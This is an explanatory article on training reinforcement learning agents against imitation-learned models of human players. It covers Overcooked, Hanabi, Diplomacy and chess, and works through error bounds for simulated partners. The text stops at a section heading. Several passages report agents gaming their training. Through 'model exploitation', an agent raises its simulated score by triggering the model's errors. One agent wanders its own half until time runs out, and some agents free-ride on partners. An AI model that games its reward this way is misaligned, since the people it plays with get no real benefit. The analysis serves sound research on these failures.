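# Training reinforcement learning agents against imitation-learned models of human players

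## Why train an agent against models of human players

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. In each situation, the agent picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game. Over many episodes, training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

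An agent learning a multiplayer game needs other players to train with. Usually it trains by self-play, against or alongside copies of itself, and programs built this way have beaten the best people at chess, Go and poker. Imitation learning instead starts from records of what people did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a neural network learns by supervised learning to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. The trained network, called a player model, outputs the probability of each move a person might make.

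Researchers first train a player model on human games, then freeze it and let a reinforcement learning agent play thousands of games with it in place of a person. The goal is for the agent to learn a best response to the model. A best response to another player's policy $h$ is any policy $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi, h)$, the agent's expected total reward when it uses $\pi$ and the other player uses $h$. As Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, if we could accurately predict what people will do in every situation, playing well with them would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. Real player models are less accurate than that, so it is unclear how much of an agent's improvement against simulated players carries over to people.

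People cannot play games as fast as reinforcement learning uses them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which established the method in a cooking game, reports about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen layout, or some 18,000 timesteps of play. One of the training methods it compares used between 5 and 11 million timesteps per agent, roughly 280 to 610 times as many. Even large archives of human games are much smaller than what an agent can use in training. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports 101,096 two-player games of the card game Hanabi, gathered from an online platform. At around 65 moves a game, that is under 7 million moves, whereas a self-play agent described in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster,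 Song and colleagues, 2018) took 16.3 billion learning steps. A player model can be trained on a small number of recorded games and then produce moves as fast as the hardware allows, giving an agent millions of timesteps of practice.

### When a human mistake helps and when it hurts

Self-play is as easy to run as training against a player model and needs no human records, so the case for a player model depends on showing that self-play falls short. Carroll and colleagues argue that it does, using two tiny games. In both, the agent chooses left or right, then the person chooses left or right, and the game ends with a score.

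In the competitive game, the agent wants the number to be high and the person wants it to be low. The agent assumes the person will play perfectly, so it expects that if it goes right, the person will go left and leave it with 3. Its other option is worse, so it goes right. The person then mistakenly goes right too, and the agent gets 7.

In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, and the best outcome on the tree is 8. To reach it, the agent must go left and the person must then go right. The agent goes left, assuming the person will make the best move, but the person goes left by mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

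Planning for a perfect player guarantees the agent a minimum reward in the competitive game, but only sets a maximum in the cooperative one. Let $r(a,b)$ be the reward after the agent makes move $a$ and the person makes move $b$. The competitive plan assumes the opponent will minimize the reward, so its value is $\max_a \min_b r(a,b) = 3$, and the agent gets at least 3 however the opponent replies. The cooperative plan assumes the partner will maximize the reward, so its value is $\max_a \max_b r(a,b) = 8$, and the agent gets at most 8 if the partner replies differently.

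In any two-player zero-sum game, however large, where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge to a minimax equilibrium. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a player who follows such an equilibrium in a balanced game will not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. A game may have several of these equilibria, but Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge* that they are interchangeable, so each player can follow a different one without doing worse. An agent trained this way therefore needs no knowledge of people to avoid losing to them on average in a balanced game. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because a good policy for one equilibrium may be useless to a partner who is playing another.

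Experiments with the board game Diplomacy suggest that self-play without human data can be enough in a two-player game but not in one that requires cooperation. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents this way for two versions of the game. In the two-player version, their agent averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. A program trained only to beat it won about 90% of the time, so it was not playing an exact equilibrium, but the human players found no comparable weakness despite unlimited practice against it. In the seven-player version, players need temporary allies to do well. There, one self-play agent among six copies of a program built on human games scored about 11%, when an equal share would be 14.3%. One copy of the human-derived program among six self-play agents scored 1.1%. Self-play agents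 from two separate training runs did even worse when they played each other, scoring 3% to 8%. The opponents in the seven-player test were programs, not people, so the evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with an agent that had become very strong only when playing with copies of itself.

In the cooperative game tree, suppose that people go the wrong way with probability $p$ after the agent goes left. Going left is then worth $8(1-p) + 1 \cdot p = 8 - 7p$. If $p$ is one half, this is 4.5, and the other branch may well be better. An agent that trains with copies of itself learns to act as if $p$ were close to zero, because its copies do not make that mistake. The remedy is to use a player model to estimate $p$ from data.

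### Hanabi and private conventions

Even two competent players can fail together if they have settled on different habits. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Copies of a self-play agent soon agree on one of the 1-point levers and score the full point every time. Separately trained agents settle on different 1-point levers, and a newcomer who picks among the nine at random will match an agent's choice only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever, which self-play never selects, is the sensible choice with a stranger.

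Hanabi is this problem on a much larger scale. It is a cooperative card game for two to five players, with a deck of 50 cards in five colours and ranks from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card it places, for a maximum of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player may:

- give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand, at the cost of one of eight shared tokens;
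- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit a stack.

Losing the third life ends the game. Under the published rules the score is then zero, though some researchers let the team keep its points, so scores from different experiments are not always comparable.

There are too few hint tokens to identify every card, so good players have to read more into a hint than its literal content. Self-play agents learn to do this too. In the agent that Foerster and colleagues trained, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour, and the partner played that card next more than 80% of the time. This code is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. It helped the agent average 24.17 points when playing with a copy of itself, but a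 person who heard "red" would look at their red cards.

Such codes work badly even between agents trained by the same self-play method. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents this way, varying only the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while the second took it to mean "play your second card". Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with a leading self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself. These games averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of them ended with the loss of all three lives. The sample was small, and the players knew the game without being experts, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

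People have conventions of their own. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the exact probability that each card played would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Across 425 games between people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) then looked for the situations that produce the difference. In the most striking one, a colour hint points at one card and the partner plays another, which no hint has ever touched. Given only the literal information, such plays should fail 69.6% of the time, but they failed 5.7% of the time. Plays after a colour hint about a different card made up 2.64% of human plays, but only 0.28% of plays by the most convention-reliant agent in the comparison, which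 had learned without human data. The human games come from a platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players probably rely on them less.

More computing power would not lead self-play to human conventions. Language is the clearest example in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 work. An agent that learned to communicate freely with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long it trained. Human records are the obvious place to learn which of the many workable conventions people use.

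### Overcooked and the question of coverage

The other relevant game is Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and the score is usually the total after 400 timesteps. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The game has no hidden cards or messages, so all the difficulty is in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

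The five standard kitchens make coordination hard in different ways. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep colliding. Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter. In Coordination Ring, the cooks circle a narrow loop and must agree on a direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the middle counter is quicker than carrying them around.

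Self-play agents also fail with human partners in Overcooked, but the reason is disputed. Carroll and colleagues describe agents in the Asymmetric Advantages layout that only ever used the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom one, the agent waited for a soup that was not coming. The agent may have been following a private convention developed in self-play, or it may never have encountered a half-full bottom pot and so not learned how to respond. If the second explanation is right, a player model would help merely because its erratic play exposes the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a small population of other agents had the same trouble. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes most of the coordination failures in the original game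 to poor coverage of its possible situations. Success in Overcooked is therefore weaker evidence for the value of human data than it first appears, since a varied enough set of artificial partners might work as well. Hanabi is a harder test of whether a player model has captured anything human, because the meaning of a hint depends on what a particular group of people has agreed.

### The central risk

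A player model can be wrong about people, and the agent trains against it anyway. In the earlier cooperative game tree, going left looks worth 7.3 if the model puts the chance of a human mistake at 10%. If real people make the mistake 60% of the time, going left is worth only 3.8, and nothing in the simulation will reveal the difference. This is worse than an ordinary forecasting error because reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward. If the model behaves in some helpful or foolish way that no person would, the agent can learn to trigger that behaviour and gain reward from it. In this failure, called model exploitation, the agent's score in simulation rises while its play with people gets no better, or gets worse. The risk is greatest in situations that the human records barely cover, and a newly trained agent tends to lead the game into them. The model may also never learn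 some human behaviour. Fukushima and Puphal found that behaviour-cloned models of Hanabi players kept the conventions that people share with self-taught agents but lost the ones that only people use.

Several kinds of evidence help show how serious the errors in a player model are. Theory can show how far these errors may inflate the agent's score, and under what assumptions. Tests against a held-out proxy, a second player model that the agent never met in training, are easy to run and repeat, but two models that learned from similar records may well share the same blind spots. Trials with human players directly measure how well the agent performs with people, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce, which is why Dizdarević and colleagues built artificial stand-ins for their benchmark and why many human trials are small. Uses outside games, such as with simulated shoppers or chat users,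 test whether the method still works when there is no agreed score and people can want very different things.

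## From game records to a training environment

To turn recorded games into a training environment, researchers choose which games to keep, represent each situation as numbers, fit the player model, check it, and have it control one player while the agent learns to control another. Carroll and colleagues documented these steps for their cooking game in enough detail to copy, and others still use their data. Seven years later, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the same records to build their own models of human players in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

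### Choosing and encoding the games

Carroll and colleagues hired players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had pairs of them play each kitchen for about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, such as 150 points in Coordination Ring. Splitting the remaining games by player gives a total of about 36,000 pairs of situation and action per kitchen.

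The filter also affects which players the model will resemble. A model fitted to these games has no examples of pairs who did worse than a lone cook, so the agent gets no deliberate practice with such partners. Large archives leave more room for choice. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3, a network that predicts human chess moves, on fast games from the website Lichess. Because most games there are between middling players, the researchers resampled the archive to make every skill level equally common. They also dropped moves made after a player's clock fell below 30 seconds, because hurried moves are noisier. Dropping them makes sense for predicting considered moves, but an opponent built this way may not blunder as people do with seconds left.

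The network takes each situation as a list of numbers. A complete description of a kitchen is a stack of grids, one for onions, one for pots and so on, and Carroll and colleagues gave their reinforcement learning agent 20 of these. For the player model, which had far fewer examples to learn from, they wrote 64 features by hand. Most of them give the distance and direction from the player to something useful: the other cook, the nearest onion, dish or soup, the dispensers, the serving counter, and the nearest pot in each of five states from empty to ready. The rest cover the player's own position, the direction the player faces, and any empty counters alongside. If people tend to walk to the nearest pot that needs an onion, a small network can learn this from these numbers without first learning to recognize a pot. The drawback is that the model cannot use any information the features leave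 out. They don't record what the partner did a few seconds ago, so the model cannot respond to a partner's habits.

Faster and more complex games need a different compromise. For *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025) recorded 48.6 hours of 28 people playing a two-against-two shooting game, which gave about 2.8 million examples at 16 per second. Their network receives distances, measured along 225 rays from the character's head, instead of the screen image. The rays are denser around the aiming point than towards the edges, much as human vision is sharpest at the centre.

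### Fitting the player model

For behaviour cloning, write $\hat h_\theta(b \mid s)$ for the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, gives to human action $b$ in situation $s$. Over $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i, b_i)$, training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat h_\theta(b_i \mid s_i).$$

An action to which the network gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss rises sharply when the network gives a low probability to the action the player took. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that reducing this loss is the same as reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the probability distribution of people's actions and the one the model predicts. The average covers only recorded situations, so the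 loss does not directly constrain the model's behaviour anywhere else.

Carroll and colleagues split the games into two halves and trained a separate model on each, one as the agent's training partner and the other as a held-out proxy. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units and fewer than 9,000 adjustable weights. They fitted each model to 85% of the examples in its half and used the other 15% to check its predictions.

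In simulation, the player model should sample its actions from the predicted probabilities. If people turn left 60% of the time and the model always picks the most likely action, it will turn left every time, and the agent will never practise for the other 40%. Carroll and colleagues saw a related problem when they replaced reinforcement learning with a planning algorithm. They made every player deterministic to keep the planning tractable, and pairs often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game.

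Even with random draws, the cloned cooks sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. A rule fixed this by making the model take a random action after three timesteps in the same position. The rule works, but it means some of the simulated person's behaviour comes from a programmer rather than the records.

Cloned players get stuck because small errors accumulate. One odd move puts the model in a situation slightly unlike those in its data, where its next prediction is worse, which takes it further from the data. The best-known alternative, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016), addresses this drift directly. It needs a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $D(s,b)$ that a pair of situation and action came from a person. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes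 a repeating cycle in which the imitating policy plays some episodes, the discriminator learns to separate the resulting pairs from the human ones, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator mistakes for human ones. In the version given in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the imitator's reward is $-\log(1 - D(s,b))$, which is 2.3 for a pair that the discriminator rates 90% likely to be human and 0.1 for one it rates 10% likely.

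Behaviour cloning matches people's choices in the situations that people reached. GAIL also tries to match how often each situation occurs, so an imitator that stood facing a wall would lose reward, because people rarely do. It requires a full reinforcement learning run just to obtain the player model, with two networks trained against each other. In preliminary tests, Carroll and colleagues got better models from behaviour cloning and dropped GAIL, although some builders of simulated online shoppers have preferred adversarial imitation. GAIL discourages the imitator from entering unfamiliar situations by itself, but when the imitator serves as a training partner, the agent may steer the game into one, and there are still no human examples of what a person would do there.

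### Checking the model, and managing with little data

The obvious check is how well the model predicts games it was not fitted to, but what counts as a good score depends on the game. In chess, Maia-3's top choice matches the human move 57.1% of the time, which is strong given that a typical position has 20 or more legal moves. The same figure would mean little in Overcooked. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) notes that people stand still on about 55% of timesteps because the timesteps pass faster than people act. A model that never moved would therefore match more than half of human actions, even though it would never complete a soup.

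Yang and colleagues had almost exactly this problem. They wanted one player model for a huge family of kitchens, which were too varied for hand-built features, and they had 20 games to train it on. Plain behaviour cloning reached a respectable loss, largely by giving too much probability to waiting. The model delivered no soups when they paired it with a copy of itself in five test kitchens.

Their remedy, the Optimal Behavior Prior, assumes that human play is closer to expert play than to random play. They first trained a self-play agent across the whole family of kitchens, then used its weights as the starting point for behaviour cloning. Because the network can already cook, the scarce human records only have to teach it how people fall short of expert play. The resulting models delivered soups at a rate much closer to the human one. Their prediction loss, however, was almost identical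 to that of the models that delivered none, so prediction loss alone is not a sufficient check.

The difference carried over to the agents. Those trained with the improved models scored highest in almost all of the test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. Those trained with the plain cloned model did worse than agents trained by ordinary self-play, so a poor enough player model can be worse than none. The "people" in this experiment were all programs, which allowed Yang and colleagues to measure the best achievable loss but leaves open how far the benefit extends to real players.

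Justesen and colleagues used a wider set of checks for their shooting game. They let six networks of different sizes play for hours, then compared round length, shots fired, movement speed and time spent in each part of the map with the human records. The smallest network kept getting stuck in corners. A mid-sized network with about 15 million weights did best overall. It closely matched the human numbers of shots and kills when attacking, but was among the worst at matching movement speed. How much such errors in a player model matter depends on what the agent will learn to rely on.

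### Placing the model inside the game

Once the player model is frozen, the agent no longer faces another player in any mathematical sense. It faces an environment that happens to contain one. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the game's own rule for the chance of moving from situation $s$ to $s'$ when the agent does $a$ and the person does $b$. The agent does not control $b$, so the chance of each next situation is a sum over everything the person might do:

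$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \hat h(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The reward is averaged in the same way, $\hat R(s,a) = \sum_b \hat h(b \mid s)\, r(s,a,b)$. The result is an ordinary single-agent problem that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. Yang and colleagues point out that solving it exactly is equivalent to finding a best response to the player model. In practice, the algorithm finds only an approximate best response.

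In one step of a made-up Overcooked game, the agent is carrying an onion and stands to the left of an empty square next to a pot. The person stands to the right of that square, facing it. Two cooks cannot occupy the same square, so we assume that neither moves if both step towards it. The agent chooses to step right.

| The person's move | Probability from the player model | Result |
|---|---|---|
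| Left, towards the same square | 0.40 | Neither cook moves |
| Stay | 0.30 | Agent reaches the square, person unchanged |
| Interact | 0.05 | Agent reaches the square, person unchanged (there is nothing in front of the person to use) |
| Up, down or right | 0.25 | Agent reaches the square, person turns or moves away |

Overcooked's rules are deterministic, so every $T$ in the sum is 0 or 1. Two human moves lead to the situation in which the agent has reached the square and the person is unchanged, so its probability is $0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35$. Altogether, the agent reaches the square with probability 0.60.

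Nobody scores on this step, but it affects later scores. Suppose reaching the square is worth 12 future points on average, a failed attempt is worth 9, and walking to a different pot is worth 10.5. Stepping right is then worth $0.6 \times 12 + 0.4 \times 9 = 10.8$, so the agent should do it. If real people head for the square 70% of the time instead of 40%, stepping right is worth only 9.9, and the other pot is the better choice.

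The training program samples moves instead of computing these sums. At each timestep, it draws one move from the player model, passes that move and the agent's to the game, and records what happens. Over many games, the averages approach the values in the formula.

The formula assumes that the player model's prediction depends only on the current situation $s$. Some models also use earlier situations. Monroe and colleagues found that giving their network the previous seven chess positions clearly improved its predictions, but going back further brought no significant gain. With such a model, $s$ has to include the relevant history, or the agent will see the simulated player act differently in the same situation for no visible reason.

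### Training the agent

Carroll and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. After each batch of games, it makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and it limits how much the policy changes in one update. Each batch contained 12,000 timesteps from 30 simultaneous games. An untrained agent moving at random would almost never complete a soup, so the researchers gave small extra rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced these rewards to zero.

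Training with a competent player model from the start worked badly in most kitchens. The model could make soups on its own, so the team earned points whether or not the agent did anything useful, and many agents never learned to cook. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with pure self-play and phased in the player model. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 timesteps, and the share of self-play then fell linearly to zero at 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need this schedule because neither cook can score alone there.

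In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), an agent trained against a population of partners also learned to free-ride. In that version of the kitchen, the agent was penalized for its own movement, which gave it another reason to leave the work to its partner.

How much practice an agent can get depends on how fast the game runs. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 kitchens in parallel at around 30,000 timesteps per second on a single graphics processor, so an agent could complete 3 billion timesteps in about a day. Commercial games rarely run this fast. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained at the game company Electronic Arts on a mobile game whose server could not run faster than normal play. The agent acted once per second and needed several hours of training for a stretch of the game that an expert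 finishes in about five minutes. At that rate, 3 billion actions in a single copy of the game would take 95 years. Drawing the graphics slows training further, which is one reason the researchers gave their agents a compact description of the game instead of images.

The player model must also be fast. Justesen and colleagues set a target of under ten milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, since a commercial game uses most of its computing power for graphics and physics. Their best overall network took 9.6 milliseconds. An earlier network that worked from screen images took 24.1, despite having fewer than half as many weights.

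### From one player to a population

A single model fitted to everyone's games learns an average that may not resemble any individual player. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (2019) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. If a population shows heads half the time, the best prediction for the population is a 50% chance of heads, which doesn't help an opponent win. But a player in that population who strictly alternates between heads and tails is perfectly predictable.

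The same thing can happen in a kitchen built around a loop. Suppose half of all people always walk clockwise and the other half always walk anticlockwise. A model with no memory will choose a new direction at every step, so the agent will learn to work with a partner that keeps changing direction, which neither group does.

The usual answer is to train with a simulated population. At the start of each game, the program draws a player model $h$ from a population $\mathcal{P}$ and keeps it until the end. The agent's goal becomes

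$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi, h)\big],$$

the highest average reward across the population. The mix matters, because an agent can score well on average while failing with a rare type of player.

One way to build a population is to fit separate models to separate groups. The original Maia project, described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), sorted chess players into bands of 100 rating points, on the grounds that no single predicted move can be right for both a beginner and an expert. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses seven skill groups and adds a selector that predicts a player's group from the first 16 moves of the game, counting both players' moves. The selector is right at most 31.7% of the time, against about 14% for random guessing among seven equal groups, so the opening moves evidently contain only a little information about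 a player's skill.

Separate models divide the data into smaller portions and cannot adjust to the opponent's level. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces them with one network that takes both players' skill levels as inputs, and it predicts better than the separate models for almost every pairing. Maia-3 turns the rating into a continuous dial. The network learns one vector of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for 5,000, and represents a rating $k$ by a blend of the two:

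$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\, e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\, e_{\text{strong}}.$$

A player rated 1,500 is thus 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". On the same test positions, the separate Maia models match 51.6% of human moves, Maia-2 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%. Most of the improvement came with Maia-3, which also added a new network design and the history of earlier positions, so the skill input accounts for only part of it. For training, the skill input is useful mainly because the designer can generate opponents at any level. Two players with the same rating can still have very different styles. Monroe and colleagues describe related systems that adapt to one named individual. One of these, Maia4All, needs only a small number of that person's games.

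A player model with memory can also capture differences between players. In the loop example, suppose that clockwise walkers go clockwise 90% of the time and the others 10%, with equal numbers of each. Before any movement, the predicted chance of a clockwise step is 50%. After one clockwise step, the walker is 90% likely to be a clockwise walker, so the prediction for the next step becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. After two, it is 89%. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the game so far from one timestep to the next, can learn this kind of inference from examples. A recurrent player model can then act as a whole population, because its first few moves in each game are random and the rest stay consistent with them.

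The agent can use memory in the same way to work out who it is playing with. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent a recurrent network and trained it to predict the next situation, which requires some prediction of what the partner will do. They could then estimate the partner's skill from the network's internal state, more accurately as a game went on. The agent also adapted to that skill, dropping its onion in the nearest pot and leaving a skilled partner to fill the other, but finishing a nearly full pot itself when the partner was weak, so that at least one soup would start cooking. With human partners, the skill estimates loosely correlated with the players' self-reported experience.

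That agent's training partners were self-play agents, trained without human data and saved at early, middle and late stages of training to imitate different skill levels. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses a similar population of 16 partners. Such partners are varied and easy to produce, but a half-trained agent may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a human novice.

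*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes an intermediate approach that needs little human data. It starts from a probability distribution over complete policies, in which better policies are more likely, and updates that distribution as a person plays a single episode. Because each candidate is a complete policy, one mistake by the person raises the predicted chance of the same mistake later, whereas most simple models of human error treat each mistake as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan report that their approach predicts people's behavior, and trains partners for them, as well as imitation does with far more data.

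The newest approach lets the designer describe the player in words. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) used a model that handles both images and text to write short descriptions of what was distinctive about each example of recorded behaviour. They then trained a behaviour-cloned policy to act on both the situation and the description, so that a designer can later supply a new description and get matching behaviour. In Cramped Room, their imitator scored 151.8 points with a stand-in for a human partner, against 115.8 for the same design without descriptions. This shows that it was a more capable teammate, but not necessarily a more human one. They tested steering with new descriptions on a robot arm pushing a box, so its value for producing varied game partners remains to be shown.

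### Two sources of reward

In Overcooked, the game computes the reward without any model of people, and a soup earns the same points whoever delivers it. The player model can still mislead the agent about which situations will arise, as in the example of the contested square, but it does not affect how many points a soup earns.

Many practical goals have no such scoreboard. A game company may want players to stay for another round, a shop wants customers to buy, and the maker of a chatbot wants users to approve of its answers. In simulation, the only available reward is then the simulated person's reaction, for instance

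$$\hat R(s,a) = \hat q(\text{stay} \mid s, a),$$

where $\hat q$ is the model's estimate of the chance that the person stays. The model now supplies both the behaviour and the grade. If it wrongly predicts that people love some action, the agent earns real reward, in the only sense available in training, for an effect that does not exist.

Reaction data can also be hard to obtain. Zhao and colleagues separate a player's skill, meaning how efficiently the player completes a task, from style, which includes what makes the game enjoyable. Skill is much easier to measure. Nobody can measure player engagement before a game is released, so the team relied on the game designers' judgement. A model fitted to that judgement would predict what designers think players want.

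### What unlimited simulated games cannot teach

However many games are simulated, everything they contain about people comes from the original records and the assumptions built into the model. Suppose a situation appears ten times in the records, people turned left in six of them, and the model learns a probability of 0.6. Ten observations leave a standard error of about 0.15, so the true figure could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. A million simulated visits to the same situation will measure the model's probability to within about 0.001, but the uncertainty about people does not shrink.

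Information theory states the general rule. Let $W$ stand for the facts about how people play, $D$ for the recorded games and $G$ for the simulated ones. The simulated games depend on people only through the records, so

$$I(W; G) \le I(W; D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. A good network can do better than simple counting, because it pools similar situations, but that skill works on the same records. The Optimal Behavior Prior also obeys the rule. It adds knowledge of how to cook, and an assumption that people roughly know how to cook too, but no new observations of anyone.

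Simulation lets an agent work out how to respond to the behaviour in the records. The records may show that people usually fetch onions by the shorter route, but not which route the agent should take in response. The agent can learn that from millions of practice games, but what it learns is only as good as the simulated behaviour it practises against. Zhao and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated team sport against opponents that followed fixed rules, one of which stopped them from chasing the ball into the other team's half. The agent learned to take the ball, wander around its own half and wait for time to run out. More practice against these opponents could have refined this habit, but could not have taught the agent that human opponents would come after the ball.

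Carroll and colleagues noticed that people adapt to an agent during a game, for example by working out which path it always takes and avoiding it. Their cloned cooks never adapt, so an agent trained with them cannot learn to make use of a partner who does.

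## Theory: how the agent comes to exploit the model's errors

An agent's score in simulation is a forecast of its score with people. Let $h$ be the policy that real people follow and $\hat h$ the player model. For an agent with policy $\pi$, the error in the forecast is

$$\Delta(\pi) = J(\pi, \hat h) - J(\pi, h),$$

which is positive when the simulated score is too high. Training changes $\pi$, so it can change this error too. If training starts from a policy $\pi_0$ and ends with $\pi$, then

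$$J(\pi,\hat h) - J(\pi_0,\hat h) = \big[J(\pi,h) - J(\pi_0,h)\big] + \big[\Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi_0)\big].$$

The left side is the improvement researchers see during training. The first bracket is the improvement with real people, and the second is the growth in the forecast's error. Model exploitation is a rise in the second bracket, which researchers cannot distinguish from a rise in the first using the simulated score alone.

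### How small errors add up over a game

Suppose that the model's move probabilities $\hat h$ differ from people's probabilities $h$ by at most $e$ in every situation $s$. The difference is half the sum of the gaps over all moves $b$, $\tfrac12\sum_b |\hat h(b \mid s) - h(b \mid s)|$. If people go left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the model predicts 60% and 40%, the difference is 0.1. The difference is also the chance that a person and the model make different moves when their random draws are matched as closely as possible.

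Now imagine two copies of a game running side by side with the same agent, one with a person and one with the model. Let $T$ from here on stand for the number of timesteps, and let each timestep pay between 0 and 1 point, depending on the situation the players have reached. The copies start out identical and separate with probability at most $e$ at each timestep, so the chance that they have separated before timestep $t$ is at most $(t-1)e$. Until then they pay the same, and afterwards they can differ by at most one point per timestep. Adding this up gives

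$$|\Delta(\pi)| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} (t-1)\,e = \frac{e\,T(T-1)}{2}.$$

The gap can therefore grow on the order of $eT^2$. A longer game gives the copies more chances to separate and more timesteps over which their scores can differ after an early separation. With $e = 0.01$, the bound is 0.45 points for a 10-step game and 1.9 points for a 20-step game.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result about learning in an imperfect model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual version is far too loose for long games, because it keeps adding $e$ even after the copies have almost certainly separated. The chance that they are still together after $t$ timesteps is at least $(1-e)^t$, which gives a sharper limit of

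$$T - \frac{1-(1-e)^T}{e}.$$

An Overcooked game lasts 400 timesteps. With $e = 0.01$, the simple bound is 798 points, although an agent can score at most 400, and the sharper bound is 302. With $e = 0.001$, the two bounds are close, at 80 and 70 points.

The example that reaches this limit has two states, one that gives a point per timestep and one that gives none. In one version of the world, the agent stays in the scoring state forever. In the other, it has a chance $e$ per timestep of moving permanently to the non-scoring state. In a comparable game, the simulated partner would never quit, while real partners would have a 1% chance of quitting at each timestep, which would end the scoring.

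Most games are more forgiving. Let $Q_t(s,a,b)$ be the expected points from timestep $t$ onwards if the person makes move $b$ now and real people play the rest. Replacing the model with a real person one timestep at a time gives an exact expression for the error:

$$\Delta(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim(\pi,\hat h)}\Big[\sum_b \big(\hat h(b \mid s_t) - h(b \mid s_t)\big)\, Q_t(s_t,a_t,b)\Big].$$

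If a single different move by the person can change the later score by at most $u$ points, each term is at most $ue$ and the whole error is at most $ueT$. In a kitchen where a collision delays both cooks by a second or two, $u$ is small and the error grows only in proportion to the length of the game. The error can again grow with the square of the game's length when one move can spoil everything that follows, as a misread hint can in Hanabi. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the same step-by-step replacement to show that an imitator's own losses grow linearly when its mistakes are recoverable.

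### Where the error counts

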